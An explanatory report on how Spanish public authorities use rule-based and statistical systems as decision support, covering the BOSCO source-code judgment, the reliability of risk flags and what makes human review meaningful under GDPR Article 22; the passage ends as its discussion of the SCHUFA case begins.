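# AI as decision support for public officials, and what makes human supervision meaningful

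## Officials, computer systems and the ways they combine

In public administration, decision support means that an official considers a computer system's output before taking a decision in their own name. Tax offices, social security institutes, police forces and town councils work this way. For example, a program may calculate a retired worker's pension, and an official signs the result. A model may estimate which firms are probably breaking the law, and inspectors visit those firms first. In other procedures, the system issues the decision and no official takes part in the individual case.

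The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and Spanish administrative law both attach special safeguards to decisions that a system takes alone. It therefore matters a great deal whether the official in a procedure has a real part in the decision, since someone who signs whatever the screen displays is involved in form only. Spain regulated automated decisions before anyone regulated artificial intelligence (AI), and its lawyers have since argued at length about how the two relate.

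### What an official decides

An administrative decision is an act by which a public authority applies the law to a particular case and settles someone's legal position, for example by granting a licence or refusing an allowance. The decision ends a procedure that includes preparatory steps, such as asking for documents or choosing whom to inspect. The law controls these steps much more lightly because they do not yet change anyone's rights.

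The same invented case serves as the example throughout. Ana has two children and a part-time job, and she applies to her regional government for a means-tested allowance. Under the rule, households with an income below €14,000 a year qualify and receive €150 a month for each child.

A norm gives only one body in the regional government, for example the head of the provincial office, the power to answer her, and that body is then "competent" to decide. Spanish administrative legislation presupposes that decisions come from the natural persons who hold these posts. Alejandro Huergo Lora, professor of administrative law at the University of Oviedo, explains this in *Informe nacional de España*, a national report on how Spanish law controls algorithmic decisions. In an earlier and fuller article, *Inteligencia artificial y Administraciones públicas* (2024), he adds that the holder must exercise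 the competence personally unless a norm provides otherwise.

An official can exercise a power personally without writing every word of the decision. A technician often drafts the report that the head of the office follows. Huergo Lora gives the example of a court that keeps two templates, one for suspending a contested act and one for refusing to suspend it. The wording is entirely predictable, and the judge decides by choosing the template.

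How much choice an official has depends on the power being exercised. Under a regulated power (*potestad reglada*), the rules allow only one lawful outcome. Ana's allowance is an example. If her household earned €11,000, she is due €300 a month, and an official cannot reduce it to €250. A discretionary power lets the authority choose between several lawful outcomes. During the COVID pandemic, one Spanish region restricted bars and restaurants to reduce contagion, while another left their opening hours and capacity unrestricted because it judged the risk bearable and the economic damage from restrictions worse. The same contagion figures could support either policy.

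Regulated decisions still cause disputes. If Ana's brother sleeps on her sofa four nights a week, somebody has to decide whether his wages count towards the household's income. According to Huergo Lora, most of the doubt in regulated decisions lies in classifying the facts legally, and the answer follows once that is done.

### Where a system gets its rules

A rule-based system applies rules that people wrote in advance, often copied from a legal norm. For Ana's allowance, a programmer reads the norm and turns it into instructions to add up the household's income, compare the total with €14,000 and multiply the number of children by €150. An official enters Ana's data, or the program fetches them from the tax agency, and the program then calculates the amount. The programmer adds nothing to the norm unless they make a mistake, which the program then repeats in every file it affects.

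A statistical system derives its rules from past data. Its developers collect many old cases with known outcomes and use mathematical methods to search them for features that tended to accompany a given outcome. The result is a model that returns a prediction, a score or a ranking for a new case. A model for Ana's allowance might use ten years of checks to estimate which applications are likely to conceal undeclared income. The patterns it relies on are not set out in any norm, and they are useful only as long as new applicants resemble the old ones.

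Authorities can use either kind of system for the same task. Cerrillo Martínez (2026) reports in *Actuación automatizada, robotizada e inteligente*, a chapter of an administrative law manual, that some Spanish authorities use software robots to find tourist apartments missing from the official register. Such robots generally follow precise, predefined rules, in this case checking whether a flat is on the register. Huergo Lora describes a model that instead picks out, from thousands of homes, those that seem most likely to be illegal tourist lets. Anyone can confirm in the register that a flat flagged by the robot is missing, whereas the model's output is a reason to inspect the home.

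Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Gemini, are statistical systems because they generate text from patterns in their training text.

The term "AI" has a less settled meaning than this distinction. Huergo Lora reserves it, in its strict sense, for systems that find their own patterns, and notes that programs for applying rules have existed for decades without anybody considering them AI. Computer science uses the term more broadly. In *Una panorámica de los sistemas de inteligencia artificial*, Tahirí Moreno (2024) describes two traditions. In "symbolic" AI, the developer sets the logical rules in advance, while "subsymbolic" AI extracts patterns from large amounts of data. The classic symbolic product is the expert system, a program that stores a specialist's knowledge and reasons from it. It counts as AI in this broader sense, even though its rules come from people.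 A public body's announcement that it uses AI therefore does not, on its own, show whether people wrote the rules or the system derived them from data.

### Four combinations

Huergo Lora combines the distinction between systems with a second distinction, between an official who acts with a computer's help and a computer that acts with no official involved. The table below gives his entries for the four combinations, and this report adds an example to each.

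| | The system applies predefined parameters | The system has autonomy (AI in the strict sense) |
|---|---|---|
| **Assisted human action** | Case-management programs. A program proposes €300 for Ana, and an official checks and signs. | Predictions of infringements, to direct inspections. A model ranks homes by the likelihood of an illegal tourist let. |
| **Automatic action** | "Robots" that issue decisions. A program grants a seafarer's retirement pension. | "Not applied (for now)". The example would be a model that refuses Ana's allowance on the strength of a score. |

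In this table, "autonomy" refers to where the content of a system's output comes from. A system can be autonomous in this sense even if every output goes to an official.

Assisted action with predefined parameters is the most common combination. The program produces a draft that the official may or may not validate, and the file usually contains no record that a program was involved.

The Instituto Social de la Marina's *Resolución de 15 de junio de 2026* (2026) provides a recent example of automatic action with predefined parameters. Since 1 July 2026, the institute, which runs social security for seafarers, has been able to issue automated decisions on contributory retirement pensions, survivors' benefits, permanent incapacity and several short-term benefits. The program determines whether to grant or refuse a benefit, and what the person receives, according to parameters fixed in the software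 beforehand. The institute's electronic seal replaces a signature. People may still have done part of the work earlier, because the program can use information obtained "automatically or not". A decision whose last step is automatic can therefore rest on a fact that an employee classified weeks before.

Other automatic systems have run for years. According to Cerrillo Martínez's chapter, a state centre for traffic reports has automatically processed more than twenty million speeding reports since its creation. The general social security system uses a program called Alfa Premium to recognise and calculate retirement pensions. Huergo Lora reports that new pensioners no longer wait months without income, but that faulty programming has miscalculated some pensions, which the administration corrected on appeal.

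Assisted action with AI in the strict sense covers most of the systems that attract public attention in Spain. VioGén assigns risk levels in reported cases of gender violence, and the authorities consider the level when choosing protective measures. RisCanvi estimates a prisoner's risk of reoffending when the prison administration considers granting leave. The competition authority's BRAVA looks for signs of collusion between companies, above all in public tenders. In each case, a person is supposed to weigh the output before the authority acts.

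Town councils are now starting to do the same. Vigo planned to open a tender in November 2026 for equipment to run its own AI, with tools to automate administrative tasks, draft reports and improve the handling of files, according to El Español's *El Concello de Vigo desarrollará una IA propia para agilizar los trámites* (2026). Such drafting counts as assistance as long as an official adopts the text as their own. In Huergo Lora's view, an official who chooses an outcome and has a language model write it up has made the decision, just as if a colleague had done the writing.

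He concedes that an official could also ask the model which outcome to choose, and the resulting document would look the same. He compares this to an official secretly tossing a coin, which the law can address only if someone proves it, and that hardly ever happens. This seems right about what courts can detect, but it understates the effect because a model that a whole department consults, unlike a coin, may push thousands of decisions in the same direction.

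### AI and automation are different things

Huergo Lora insists that AI does not equal automation ("IA no equivale a automatización"). In Spain, the two have mostly been used separately. Authorities automate decisions when the law allows only one answer, which leaves little for a predictive model to add. They use predictive models when they have discretion, and a person normally still makes the decision.

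Public discussion regularly confuses decisions made by officials, by fixed rules and by statistical models. When the seafarers' institute extended its automation, La Voz de Galicia ran the headline *La inteligencia artificial concede las pensiones del mar* ("Artificial intelligence grants the pensions of the sea", 2026). The institute's resolution describes preset parameters and never uses the term "artificial intelligence". A seafarer who believes that an AI refused the pension may suspect a hidden score instead of looking for a wrong contribution record or an error in the code. Conversely, an official's signature may reassure people about a decision that in substance came from a statistical model.

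### The empty cell

Huergo Lora offers a structural explanation for why nobody in Spain had combined automatic action with AI in the strict sense. Most norms attach a consequence to a fact, which the authority has to establish, but a statistical system produces probabilities. Suppose a model gives an 85 per cent chance that Ana has undeclared income. The authority could reasonably ask to see her bank statements, but it could not refuse her the allowance on that basis, because the rule excludes only people who earn €14,000 or more, not everyone who resembles them.

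Errors are therefore easier to tolerate when an inspector checks the case, because an inspector who visits an innocent person finds nothing and no penalty follows. When a system issues penalties directly, its errors penalise people who did nothing wrong. Where the norm leaves a choice between values, as with the COVID restrictions, a model can estimate contagion or economic loss, but on his account somebody still has to choose which interest to put first.

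He does allow an exception for norms that make a decision depend on a "risk". Risk is itself a matter of probability, so a predictive model can help to show that the legal condition is met. The explanation therefore accounts for why the cell is hard to fill but does not rule out filling it.

He wrote "for now" in a report that covers case law up to September 2025. By then, the law in some regions already allowed what this cell describes. A 2023 decree-law in Extremadura lets the regional administration use AI systems to adopt administrative acts. Galicia and Castilla-La Mancha passed laws in 2025 that, according to Cerrillo Martínez, leave room for AI to produce acts that require neither subjective assessment nor legal interpretation. There is less evidence that administrations actually use AI in this way.

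One possible example is Kit Digital, a grant programme for businesses. A robot checks applicants against tax and company registers, which is ordinary rule-based work. Later, when the administration verifies how businesses spent the money, generative AI analyses their paperwork and flags doubtful cases for a person to examine, according to Huergo Lora. If nobody opens the other files, the AI has in effect approved them.

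Traffic enforcement provides another example. TodoAlicante (2025) reported plans for cameras that scan the inside of cars in a lane reserved for vehicles with at least two occupants. AI would analyse the images in real time, and people driving alone would be fined €200. The cameras are decision support if an officer confirms each image before the fine goes out; otherwise, the decision is fully automated.

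Neither example involves discretion. In both, the model would establish a fact (the invoice is in order, the passenger seat is empty) and a fixed rule would then determine the decision. This is probably the most likely way for the cell to fill. The structural explanation also covers it least well, because recognising a passenger in a photograph is much closer to finding a fact than predicting fraud is. The cell is considerably less empty than it was, but there is still no clear Spanish case of a statistical system issuing final decisions on individuals without human review.

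### Three activities called supervision

Officials, legislators and vendors all promise human "supervision" of these systems, and they may mean quite different activities by it.

Case-level supervision takes place before the decision. An official opens Ana's file, sees that the program proposes refusing the allowance because the household earned €16,000, and notices that this figure includes her brother's wages. If the brother does not belong to the household, the official can override the proposal and grant the allowance. How far an official can check a proposal depends on the kind of system that produced it.

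Review on request happens after the decision, and only if the person affected asks for it. In this arrangement, the program refuses Ana automatically, and an employee first looks at her file when she complains. For the automated decisions it permits, the GDPR requires safeguards that include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to express one's point of view and to contest the decision. At the seafarers' institute, the provincial director for the applicant's place of residence is responsible for appeals. Such a review can correct Ana's case, but it doesn't help a neighbour with the same problem who believed the refusal letter and didn't complain. In Huergo Lora's assessment, a separate remedy for automated decisions has not become established in Spanish practice, even though the GDPR seems to call for one.

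In system-level supervision, a designated body tests the program, monitors its results and audits its code. It might discover that the software adds lodgers' wages to household income in every file, and have the fault corrected for everyone, but it would not discover that Ana's brother moved out in March. For seafarers' benefits, the Instituto Social de la Marina has its own social security department define the specifications, for most benefits together with the national social security institute. The social security system's IT department then programs, maintains, supervises and audits the software. The same department therefore writes and audits the code, which is a weakness if the audit is meant to be independent.

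A public body can truthfully claim that people supervise its system even if no one looks at any file before the decision is made. The seafarers' scheme provides for system-level supervision and appeals, but its automated decisions cannot have case-level supervision, because Spanish law defines automated administrative action as action in which no public employee directly intervenes. The statute that authorises the scheme's automated decisions excludes non-contributory pensions, which depend on the claimant's means much as Ana's allowance does.

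## What an official can check: rules and scores

An official who doubts a rule-based result can recalculate it by applying the rule in the norm to the facts in the file. If the answers differ, the system's result is wrong. The official can't check a statistical score this way, because no norm fixes what the score should be. Checking the output before signing therefore involves quite different work depending on the system that produced it.

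### Doing the sum again

Suppose Ana's payslips show €1,050 a month, paid twelve times a year, and nobody else in her household has an income. The official multiplies 1,050 by 12 and gets €12,600, which is below €14,000, so Ana qualifies. With two children at €150 each, she receives €300 a month. The check takes a few minutes and needs no knowledge of programming.

The code could also contain a mistake. Suppose the programmer wrote an instruction that multiplies every monthly wage by 14, because many Spanish employers pay salaries in fourteen instalments. For Ana, the program would calculate €14,700 and propose a refusal. An official who redid the sum would find the mistake at once.

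The program will make the same error for everyone in Ana's position. Applicants who receive twelve instalments of between €1,000 and about €1,166 earn less than the €14,000 annual limit, but the program puts them all at or above it. If 3,000 people in that band apply, the program will propose 3,000 wrong refusals, whereas a careless clerk would probably have got some of them right. Outside the band, the error does no visible harm. Someone on €800 a month earns €9,600 a year. The program calculates €11,200, but the application is granted either way. An official could approve hundreds of such files and conclude that the program works.

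How easily an official can spot an error depends on what the screen shows. If it shows "Annual income: €14,700", anyone with the payslips at hand can see that the figure is wrong. If it shows only "not eligible", the official has to redo the whole calculation to find out whether anything is wrong with it. Even then, redoing the calculation won't reveal a wrong entry. If someone has wrongly entered Ana's brother as a member of the household, both a faultless program and an official who repeats the calculation with the same entries will get a wrong answer.

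Because anyone can repeat the calculation, Huergo Lora concludes that a decision under a regulated power is lawful if it matches the norm, whether a person or a program reached it. The use of a computer alone neither justifies Ana's refusal nor makes it unlawful. In his view, Ana and the judge do not strictly need the source code (the program's instructions as the programmers wrote them), because they can compare the refusal directly with the norm.

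*El principio de presunción de falibilidad de las decisiones algorítmicas desfavorables* (Tahirí Moreno, 2023) proposes a presumption that unfavourable automated results may be wrong. Favourable results would be issued at once, with no human check. An unfavourable result would count only as a preparatory step, with reasons in ordinary language, and could not be the sole basis for the final decision. Officials would therefore spend their time on the cases where a mistake does the most harm. Tahirí Moreno expects this to be workable because errors are easy to identify when the authority has no discretion. But some errors would still be missed. If the code counted only one child per household, Ana would receive €150 a month instead of €300, and no official would check the error because the program would record the result as favourable.

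He is less convincing when he recommends "supervised" machine learning for regulated decisions because, he says, its developers fix the results in advance and always know the answer. That describes a program of written rules, whereas a supervised model learns from old cases that people have labelled "grant" or "refuse", and it can mislabel a new case. An official could still catch the error by applying the norm to the file, but the programmers would have no faulty instruction to correct.

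### Results that one file cannot confirm

An official can't check every result under fixed rules this way. One of Huergo Lora's examples is a lottery to choose the panel that will select a candidate for a public post. The software produces a random number, and nobody can repeat the draw to see whether the same names come out. A single result also gives almost no information about whether every eligible person had the same chance, which is what matters. He therefore thinks that anyone who raises doubts about the software should get access to it, so that an expert can examine it like the drum and balls of a manual draw.

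He also mentions a "reverse audit", which tests the software from outside by running the draw thousands of times and counting how often each name comes up. With 100 eligible people and 10,000 draws of one name, each name should come up about 100 times, and a name that came up 300 times would be a clear sign of a fault. The test would not reveal whether somebody repeated the original draw until a convenient name appeared, so the authority would also need a reliable record of that draw.

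According to Huergo Lora, on 10 September 2025 the Supreme Court admitted cassation appeal 3998/2025, on whether there is a right of access to a lottery algorithm's source code. Admission means only that the court considered the question worth deciding.

His other example, which has reached the Italian courts, is the allocation of posts to large numbers of public employees. The norm fixes how many points each merit is worth, and the software assigns posts by points and preferences, without anyone exercising discretion. Suppose an employee with 62 points asks for Oviedo first and Gijón second, and is sent to Avilés. Her file contains her points and preferences, but the result is correct only if the people who got Oviedo and Gijón had better claims than hers, and their places depended on other people's applications. To check one result, an official needs everybody's data and has to rerun the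 whole allocation, ideally with a second program that someone else has written from the same norm.

### BOSCO and the source code

The leading Spanish case on access to a public body's code concerns an ordinary eligibility check that can, in principle, be confirmed from a single file. Electricity companies use the software, BOSCO, to check whether applicants meet the legal requirements for the *bono social*, a discount on vulnerable consumers' electricity bills. The requirements include income limits and take account of family situation and circumstances such as disability. BOSCO consults connected databases, including those of the tax agency and social security, and returns a positive or negative result without reasons. If the databases lack the necessary information, it reports that it cannot calculate a result, and the applicant must supply documents.

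Civio, a non-profit foundation that monitors public institutions, alleged that BOSCO was wrongly refusing the discount to widows and requiring large families to give a consent that no legal rule demanded. Both errors would repeat across a whole category of applicants. Civio wanted the code so it could check for more errors.

The dispute lasted seven years and ended with a judgment of Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025). According to the judgment, Civio asked the Ministry for Ecological Transition in September 2018 for the program's technical specification, test results, source code and anything else that would explain how it worked. The ministry did not answer, which counted as a refusal. In February 2019 the Transparency Council, which hears complaints about access to public information, ordered the ministry to hand over everything except the source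 code, which it considered protected by intellectual property. Civio then received a functional analysis, which describes what the program does, and a set of test cases, which describe how it should respond to applicants in different situations.

Civio went to court for the code and lost twice. In 2021 the court of first instance held that the two documents already showed how the program worked. It added that an administrative body, not the program, made the decision, so anyone who disagreed could appeal. In 2024, on appeal, the Audiencia Nacional upheld the intellectual property objection and relied heavily on a security report from the Ministry of Industry. That ministry's technical unit runs BOSCO for the Ministry for Ecological Transition. According to the Tribunal Supremo, the ministry warned in the report that an attacker could study the code, find a flaw unknown to the people defending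 the system, and use it to reach data on applicants' income, disabilities or history of gender violence.

Civio argued before the Supreme Court that the rules on the discount gave the administration no part in assessing applicants, so the program, BOSCO, made the decision. Counsel for the State replied that the requirements are in the legislation, not in the software. On this view, an applicant rejected by BOSCO has to prove that they meet those requirements, not that the program malfunctioned.

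The State's reply is close to Huergo Lora's position. It holds for a widow who knows the rules, has her papers in order and decides to appeal, but it doesn't help widows who accept the refusal. BOSCO also made it unnecessarily hard to compare a decision with the rules, because an applicant who receives only a "no" has no figure to check against her own documents.

The Supreme Court ruled for Civio on 11 September 2025. Quintana Carretero, the judge who drafted the judgment, has since explained in *Transparencia y derecho de acceso a la información pública* how the court weighed the interests involved. The court accepted that copyright covers BOSCO. But copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment, and that purpose matters less when the administration itself writes a program for a public task. A signed undertaking on the use of the code could limit any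 remaining harm.

The court agreed that disclosure makes a program's vulnerabilities more serious, but it refused to treat secrecy as a general principle of computer security. It found that the State had not described the risks precisely enough, that they concerned one limited application, and that designers can usually foresee such risks and protect against them. The court weighed these risks against the fact that the program affected social rights and its results came without reasons. It concluded that a functional explanation was not enough because only the code would let Civio verify in detail that the program's instructions matched the norms.

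The last step is persuasive. A functional analysis describes what the programmers meant to write. If they meant to multiply Ana's wage by the number of instalments but typed 14, the program will be wrong even though the analysis is correct. Test cases would reveal the mistake only if one of them fell in the affected band. But Civio had identified two faults without any code, so reading the code is not the only way to find errors.

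The court said that access to source code may sometimes be necessary to check that a system conforms to the rules it applies, which is narrower than a general right to see public code. The ruling rests on the Constitution and the 2013 transparency statute. Quintana Carretero notes that AI legislation played no direct part because Civio's request dated from 2018. He expects intellectual property to be a stronger obstacle when a private company owns the program, although contracts for custom-made software should normally transfer the rights to the administration. He concedes that access to code is neither the only answer nor the best one, since most citizens cannot read it. Where access is not feasible, he wants other safeguards, such as examination by an independent body, and suggests Spain's AI supervision agency for the role.

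Lawyers also disagree about what such a program is. Civio had argued that BOSCO translates legislation into computer language and should, like legislation, fall outside copyright. The court rejected this and classed the program as a tool, neither a regulation nor an administrative act. *El empleo opaco de IA o algoritmos por los poderes públicos* (2026) argues instead that public algorithms determine decisions in advance, as regulations do, and should therefore meet the same standards of transparency. That description is accurate for applicants who never appeal, because the multiplication by 14 is the rule that governs their case. The analogy weakens when someone does appeal, because a judge who finds that the code departs from the law applies the law and only has to annul the refusal.

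An official handling a single case needs the input figures, the intermediate results and the legal provision behind each step. The code would be of little use to them, even if they could read it. It matters more to whoever is responsible for the whole system, because that person can correct an error for everyone it affects.

### "It only applies the law"

Being able to repeat a calculation does not help if the official sees no reason to do it. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) describes how this could happen with Avola, a rule engine that helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city assess eligibility for welfare benefits. Avola holds the legal conditions as explicit rules, which legal experts have validated, and applies them to an applicant's data. According to the city's public register of algorithms, Avola only supports the decision and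 a caseworker has the final say.

The researchers constructed a scenario in which the official databases hold out-of-date information about an applicant. Avola applies the correct rule to the wrong facts and recommends a refusal. The caseworker believes Avola simply "implements the law", without the biases that people associate with data-driven systems, and so sees no reason to look for errors, and an eligible person loses the benefit.

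This hypothetical case comes from a safety analysis that the researchers carried out with eight people from the municipality, the ombudsman's office and civil society organisations, none of whom was a caseworker. The study therefore doesn't show whether or how often caseworkers accept Avola's mistakes. The mechanism is still plausible, because a program that "only applies the law" may apply it to incorrect data.

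One participant suggested a further pressure to follow the recommendation. Caseworkers may be short of time, and may have to write a justification for quality-control staff whenever they depart from it, which would make disagreeing more work than agreeing.

The study's evidence about the city's own checks is firmer. The researchers obtained the assessment of Avola's effects on fundamental rights, which included a question about error metrics. The city answered that error happens but is "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". It also mentioned "legal tests" before deployment but did not describe them. De Troya and colleagues acknowledge that the developer may test the tool more rigorously than the assessment shows, and that the municipality may have lacked the expertise to fill it in properly. But a city that does not count errors has no basis for calling them marginal. It could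 start by counting, for each rule, the recommendations that caseworkers override and the complaints that succeed. Twenty successful complaints about the same rule would point to a fault that officials could not see in any single file.

### Whether a rule-based tool is AI in European law

The EU's AI Act imposes duties, including human oversight, on high-risk systems, but only those that meet its definition of an AI system. That definition, in Article 3(1), covers machine-based systems that operate with some degree of autonomy and infer from their input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Every program derives an output from an input, so "infer" must mean something more than carrying out instructions.

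Recital 12 of the Act, part of the preamble that guides its interpretation, excludes from the Act's definition of AI systems those that rest on rules defined solely by people to execute operations automatically. It names two families of techniques that allow inference: machine learning, and "logic- and knowledge-based" approaches, which draw conclusions from encoded knowledge. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition likewise exclude basic data processing that follows fixed, explicit instructions, but they treat some expert systems as AI because these reason from knowledge supplied by specialists.

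The program for Ana's allowance falls outside the definition because it adds, compares and multiplies in steps that a person specified. BOSCO seems similar, based on the judgment's description. Avola is a little harder to classify without knowing how its engine works. The exclusion applies if it only runs through conditions that people wrote, but there is a case for calling it AI if it combines encoded legal knowledge to reach conclusions that nobody wrote out as a rule. The city's register labels it high risk, but that label does not determine its status under the Act.

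Quintana Carretero reads the definition more broadly. His paraphrase of Article 3(1) includes techniques based on logic and knowledge, and he counts "symbolic" AI, which works with predetermined rules, among AI systems. That fits the older usage in computer science and is right for expert systems that reason, but it is hard to reconcile with the recital if it covers every program that contains legal rules. The guidelines do not bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has final authority over what the definition means.

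Under the narrower reading, a program that wrongly refuses 3,000 families because of one multiplication can fall entirely outside the Act, while a modest statistical model that does less damage may be covered. The transparency statute on which BOSCO was decided and the authority's duty to apply the rule correctly both hold whether or not the program is labelled "AI".

### What a flag is worth

Access to the code helps much less with a statistical system, such as the model that puts the chance of undeclared income in Ana's case at 85 per cent. An engineer can run the model again on the same data and get the same figure, but this shows only that the calculation is consistent. Quintana Carretero accepts that with deep learning, which passes data through many layers of calculation, a particular result remains difficult to explain even with access to the code.

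An authority can test how the model performs over many cases. If it is well calibrated, about 85 of every 100 people with Ana's score will turn out to have undeclared income. The other 15 will have the same score but no undeclared income.

Many systems flag a case for an official when its score passes a certain threshold. The chance that a flagged case is a real breach depends on the model's error rates and on how common breaches are. In a hypothetical population of 100,000 benefit recipients, 2 per cent are in breach of the rules. The model flags 80 per cent of those in breach and wrongly flags 5 per cent of those who comply.

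| | In breach | Compliant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 4,900 | 6,500 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 93,100 | 93,500 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Of the 6,500 flags, 1,600 are correct, or 24.6 per cent. About one flag in four is right, even though the model catches four breaches in five. The reason is that compliant people outnumber the others by 49 to 1, so a small error rate among them produces more flags than a high success rate among the few who are in breach. In general, if *b* is the share of people in breach, *d* the share of breaches that the model flags, and *f* the share of compliant people whom it flags, then

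share of flags that are correct = (*b* × *d*) ÷ (*b* × *d* + (1 − *b*) × *f*).

If the breach rate were 10 per cent, 64 per cent of the same model's flags would be correct. At a breach rate of 0.5 per cent, only about 7 per cent would be. A model that did well in a trial on a high-risk group can therefore do badly when an authority applies it to everyone.

The model is still useful. Inspectors who chose 6,500 people at random would expect to find 130 in breach, but among the 6,500 people flagged they find 1,600. A flag is therefore a very good reason to open a file, but it does not justify stopping a payment, because an official who simply confirmed every flag would make 4,900 wrong decisions.

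The official should know these rates before opening the first file, and should be wary of a single figure for "accuracy". The model in the example classifies 94,700 of the 100,000 people correctly, so its supplier could truthfully advertise 94.7 per cent accuracy, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 98 per cent. The share of flags that prove correct is more useful to the official, and the authority can learn it by recording what each inspection finds. To estimate how many breaches the model misses, the authority also has to inspect a random sample of people without a flag. Outsiders often cannot work out these figures, since authorities such as tax agencies keep their selection systems secret.

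Even knowing the rates, the official needs independent evidence to tell whether a particular flag is correct. Suppose they ask all 6,500 people for bank statements, and unexplained deposits turn up for 60 per cent of those in breach and 3 per cent of the rest. That leaves 960 people in breach and 147 who are compliant, so almost 87 per cent of the remaining suspicions are correct. This improvement depends on the statements adding new information. If the model had already used the same deposits to produce its flags, the official would be counting the same evidence twice. Because the remaining group still includes 147 innocent people, the official has to ask each person where the money came from.

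The answer may be a fact the model lacked. Ana's deposits might be from selling her car, or money from her brother for the electricity bill. A model trained on bank records and past inspections has no field for either explanation, but an official can ask for the sale contract. A general impression that Ana is honest is a much weaker reason to set the flag aside, because it gives the official nothing to verify or put in the file.

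## When a decision counts as solely automated under the GDPR

If an official refuses Ana the allowance only because a model flagged her, instead of asking for the sale contract and deciding on that evidence, European data protection law may treat the refusal as though no official had taken part. Article 22 of the GDPR covers decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects on a person or "similarly significantly" affect them. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan.

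### Decision, automation and effect

Article 22 applies only to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have serious enough effects. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, a lawyer's commentary, describes a decision as a choice between at least two alternatives that has an effect in the outside world. Neither a general rule nor a mere recommendation is a decision about an individual. The complexity of the technology doesn't matter, so a program that adds up Ana's wages and compares the total with €14,000 can make a decision in this sense, as can a statistical model. But Helbing requires some evaluation of the person, which excludes a door lock that only compares fingerprints.

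Refusing a social benefit has a legal effect because it determines what the applicant is entitled to. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention as examples of decisions with "similarly significant" effects.

According to Helbing, only adverse decisions count, so the rule doesn't cover a program that grants Ana everything she asked for. This is an interpretation, because the GDPR article mentions legal effects without saying they must be adverse. It is a sensible one, since people rarely need protection from a decision that grants their application in full. Under this interpretation, the authority must compare the result with the application, because paying Ana for one child instead of two means refusing half her claim.

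### A right that works as a prohibition

Article 22 gives people a "right not to be subject" to such decisions, and lawyers long disagreed about whether a person had to invoke the right for it to apply. If so, the regional government could refuse thousands of allowances automatically and involve an official only when an applicant objected. If the article is a prohibition, each of those refusals is unlawful from the start unless an exception applies, even if the applicant never objects.

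The wording and the article's place among the individual's rights favour the narrower reading, under which people must invoke the right themselves. But Helbing argues that protection that depends on people knowing about it would fail those who don't. The exception for explicit consent also supports reading the article as a general prohibition, because requiring consent would be odd if silence were already enough to allow an automated decision. Levitina (2024), in *Los seres humanos en la toma de decisiones automatizada*, likewise describes the right as functioning as a general prohibition.

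In its 2023 judgment on the credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 22 contains a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected does not invoke it.

The Dutch data protection authority has since applied the prohibition in a large case against Uber. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* (2026), Uber's system automatically deactivated drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customer ratings fell too low, and the drivers lost their income from the platform while their accounts were inactive. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned incidents between 2018 and 2022. The fine also covers Uber's failure to inform drivers properly. Uber has appealed, and no court has given a final ruling.

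### Permission by law

Article 22(2) allows solely automated decisions in three situations: when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, and when the person explicitly consents. The contract exception is of little use to an authority that pays a benefit under a legal rule. Consent is doubtful too, because it must be freely given, and an applicant who needs the money can hardly refuse the procedure for getting it. Public bodies therefore rely mainly on authorisation by law.

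The authorising law must also contain suitable measures to protect the people affected. In Helbing's view, it need not be an act of parliament, but an authority's internal instructions are not enough because the public cannot foresee what they contain. The AI Act does not qualify either, because it regulates products and procedures without authorising any particular decision. Germany's administrative procedure statute, for example, permits fully automated administrative acts only where the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of appraisal, so a person has to assess a plea of undue hardship. Spain's general provision on automated administrative acts is Article 41 of Law 40/2015.

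Article 22(3) sets three minimum safeguards: human intervention, the chance to express a view and the chance to contest the decision. It applies only to the contract and consent exceptions, not to decisions authorised by law. Read in isolation, it would give a bank's customer firmer guarantees than a benefit claimant. The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in the SCHUFA judgment, saying that an authorising law must provide at least the same three rights and require appropriate statistical methods and measures to prevent and correct errors.

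The person who intervenes under these rights may still confirm the refusal, but only after reconsidering it on the merits. Helbing adds that someone must actually consider what Ana submits, so a menu of ready-made objections on a website would not be enough.

Under Article 22(4), an otherwise permitted automated decision may use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity, only with the person's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest. In both cases, there must also be measures to protect the person. This matters for benefits that take disability into account, such as the electricity discount.

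### What "solely" means

In 2017, the Article 29 Working Party, the body of EU data protection authorities that the European Data Protection Board later replaced, adopted guidelines that reject a literal reading of "solely" in Article 22. Under that reading, an authority could easily avoid the article by adding a signature to each automated refusal. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the guidelines require human involvement to be meaningful, so a token review does not count. The Board endorsed the guidelines on 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply.

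In Levitina's summary of the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider several sources of information. The decision remains solely automated if someone applies automated profiles to people but has no real influence on the result. The same standard applies to a person who reviews a decision afterwards under Article 22(3). Regulators, including the UK's, have since developed more detailed criteria.

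Helbing sets two conditions for a decision not to count as solely automated: the case handler must have a margin of decision and must use it. "Margin" has to mean the power to depart from the program's output, because otherwise no official could ever play a real part in a decision made under regulated powers.

An official can use that power without disagreeing with the program often. Suppose the program is right in 99 per cent of files. A careful official will confirm 99 per cent of its proposals, and one who never opens a file will confirm 100 per cent. These rates look almost the same in a management report, so Helbing treats a high confirmation rate as an indication of automation, not as proof. The test is whether the official had the time and competence to review the substance, and did so.

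### SCHUFA: the score as the decision

The Working Party's test concerns the person who takes the final step. In case C-634/21, the Court of Justice considered an earlier step, taken by a different organisation, SCHUFA. This German company uses data about people to calculate how likely they are to meet their payment obligations, and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses.

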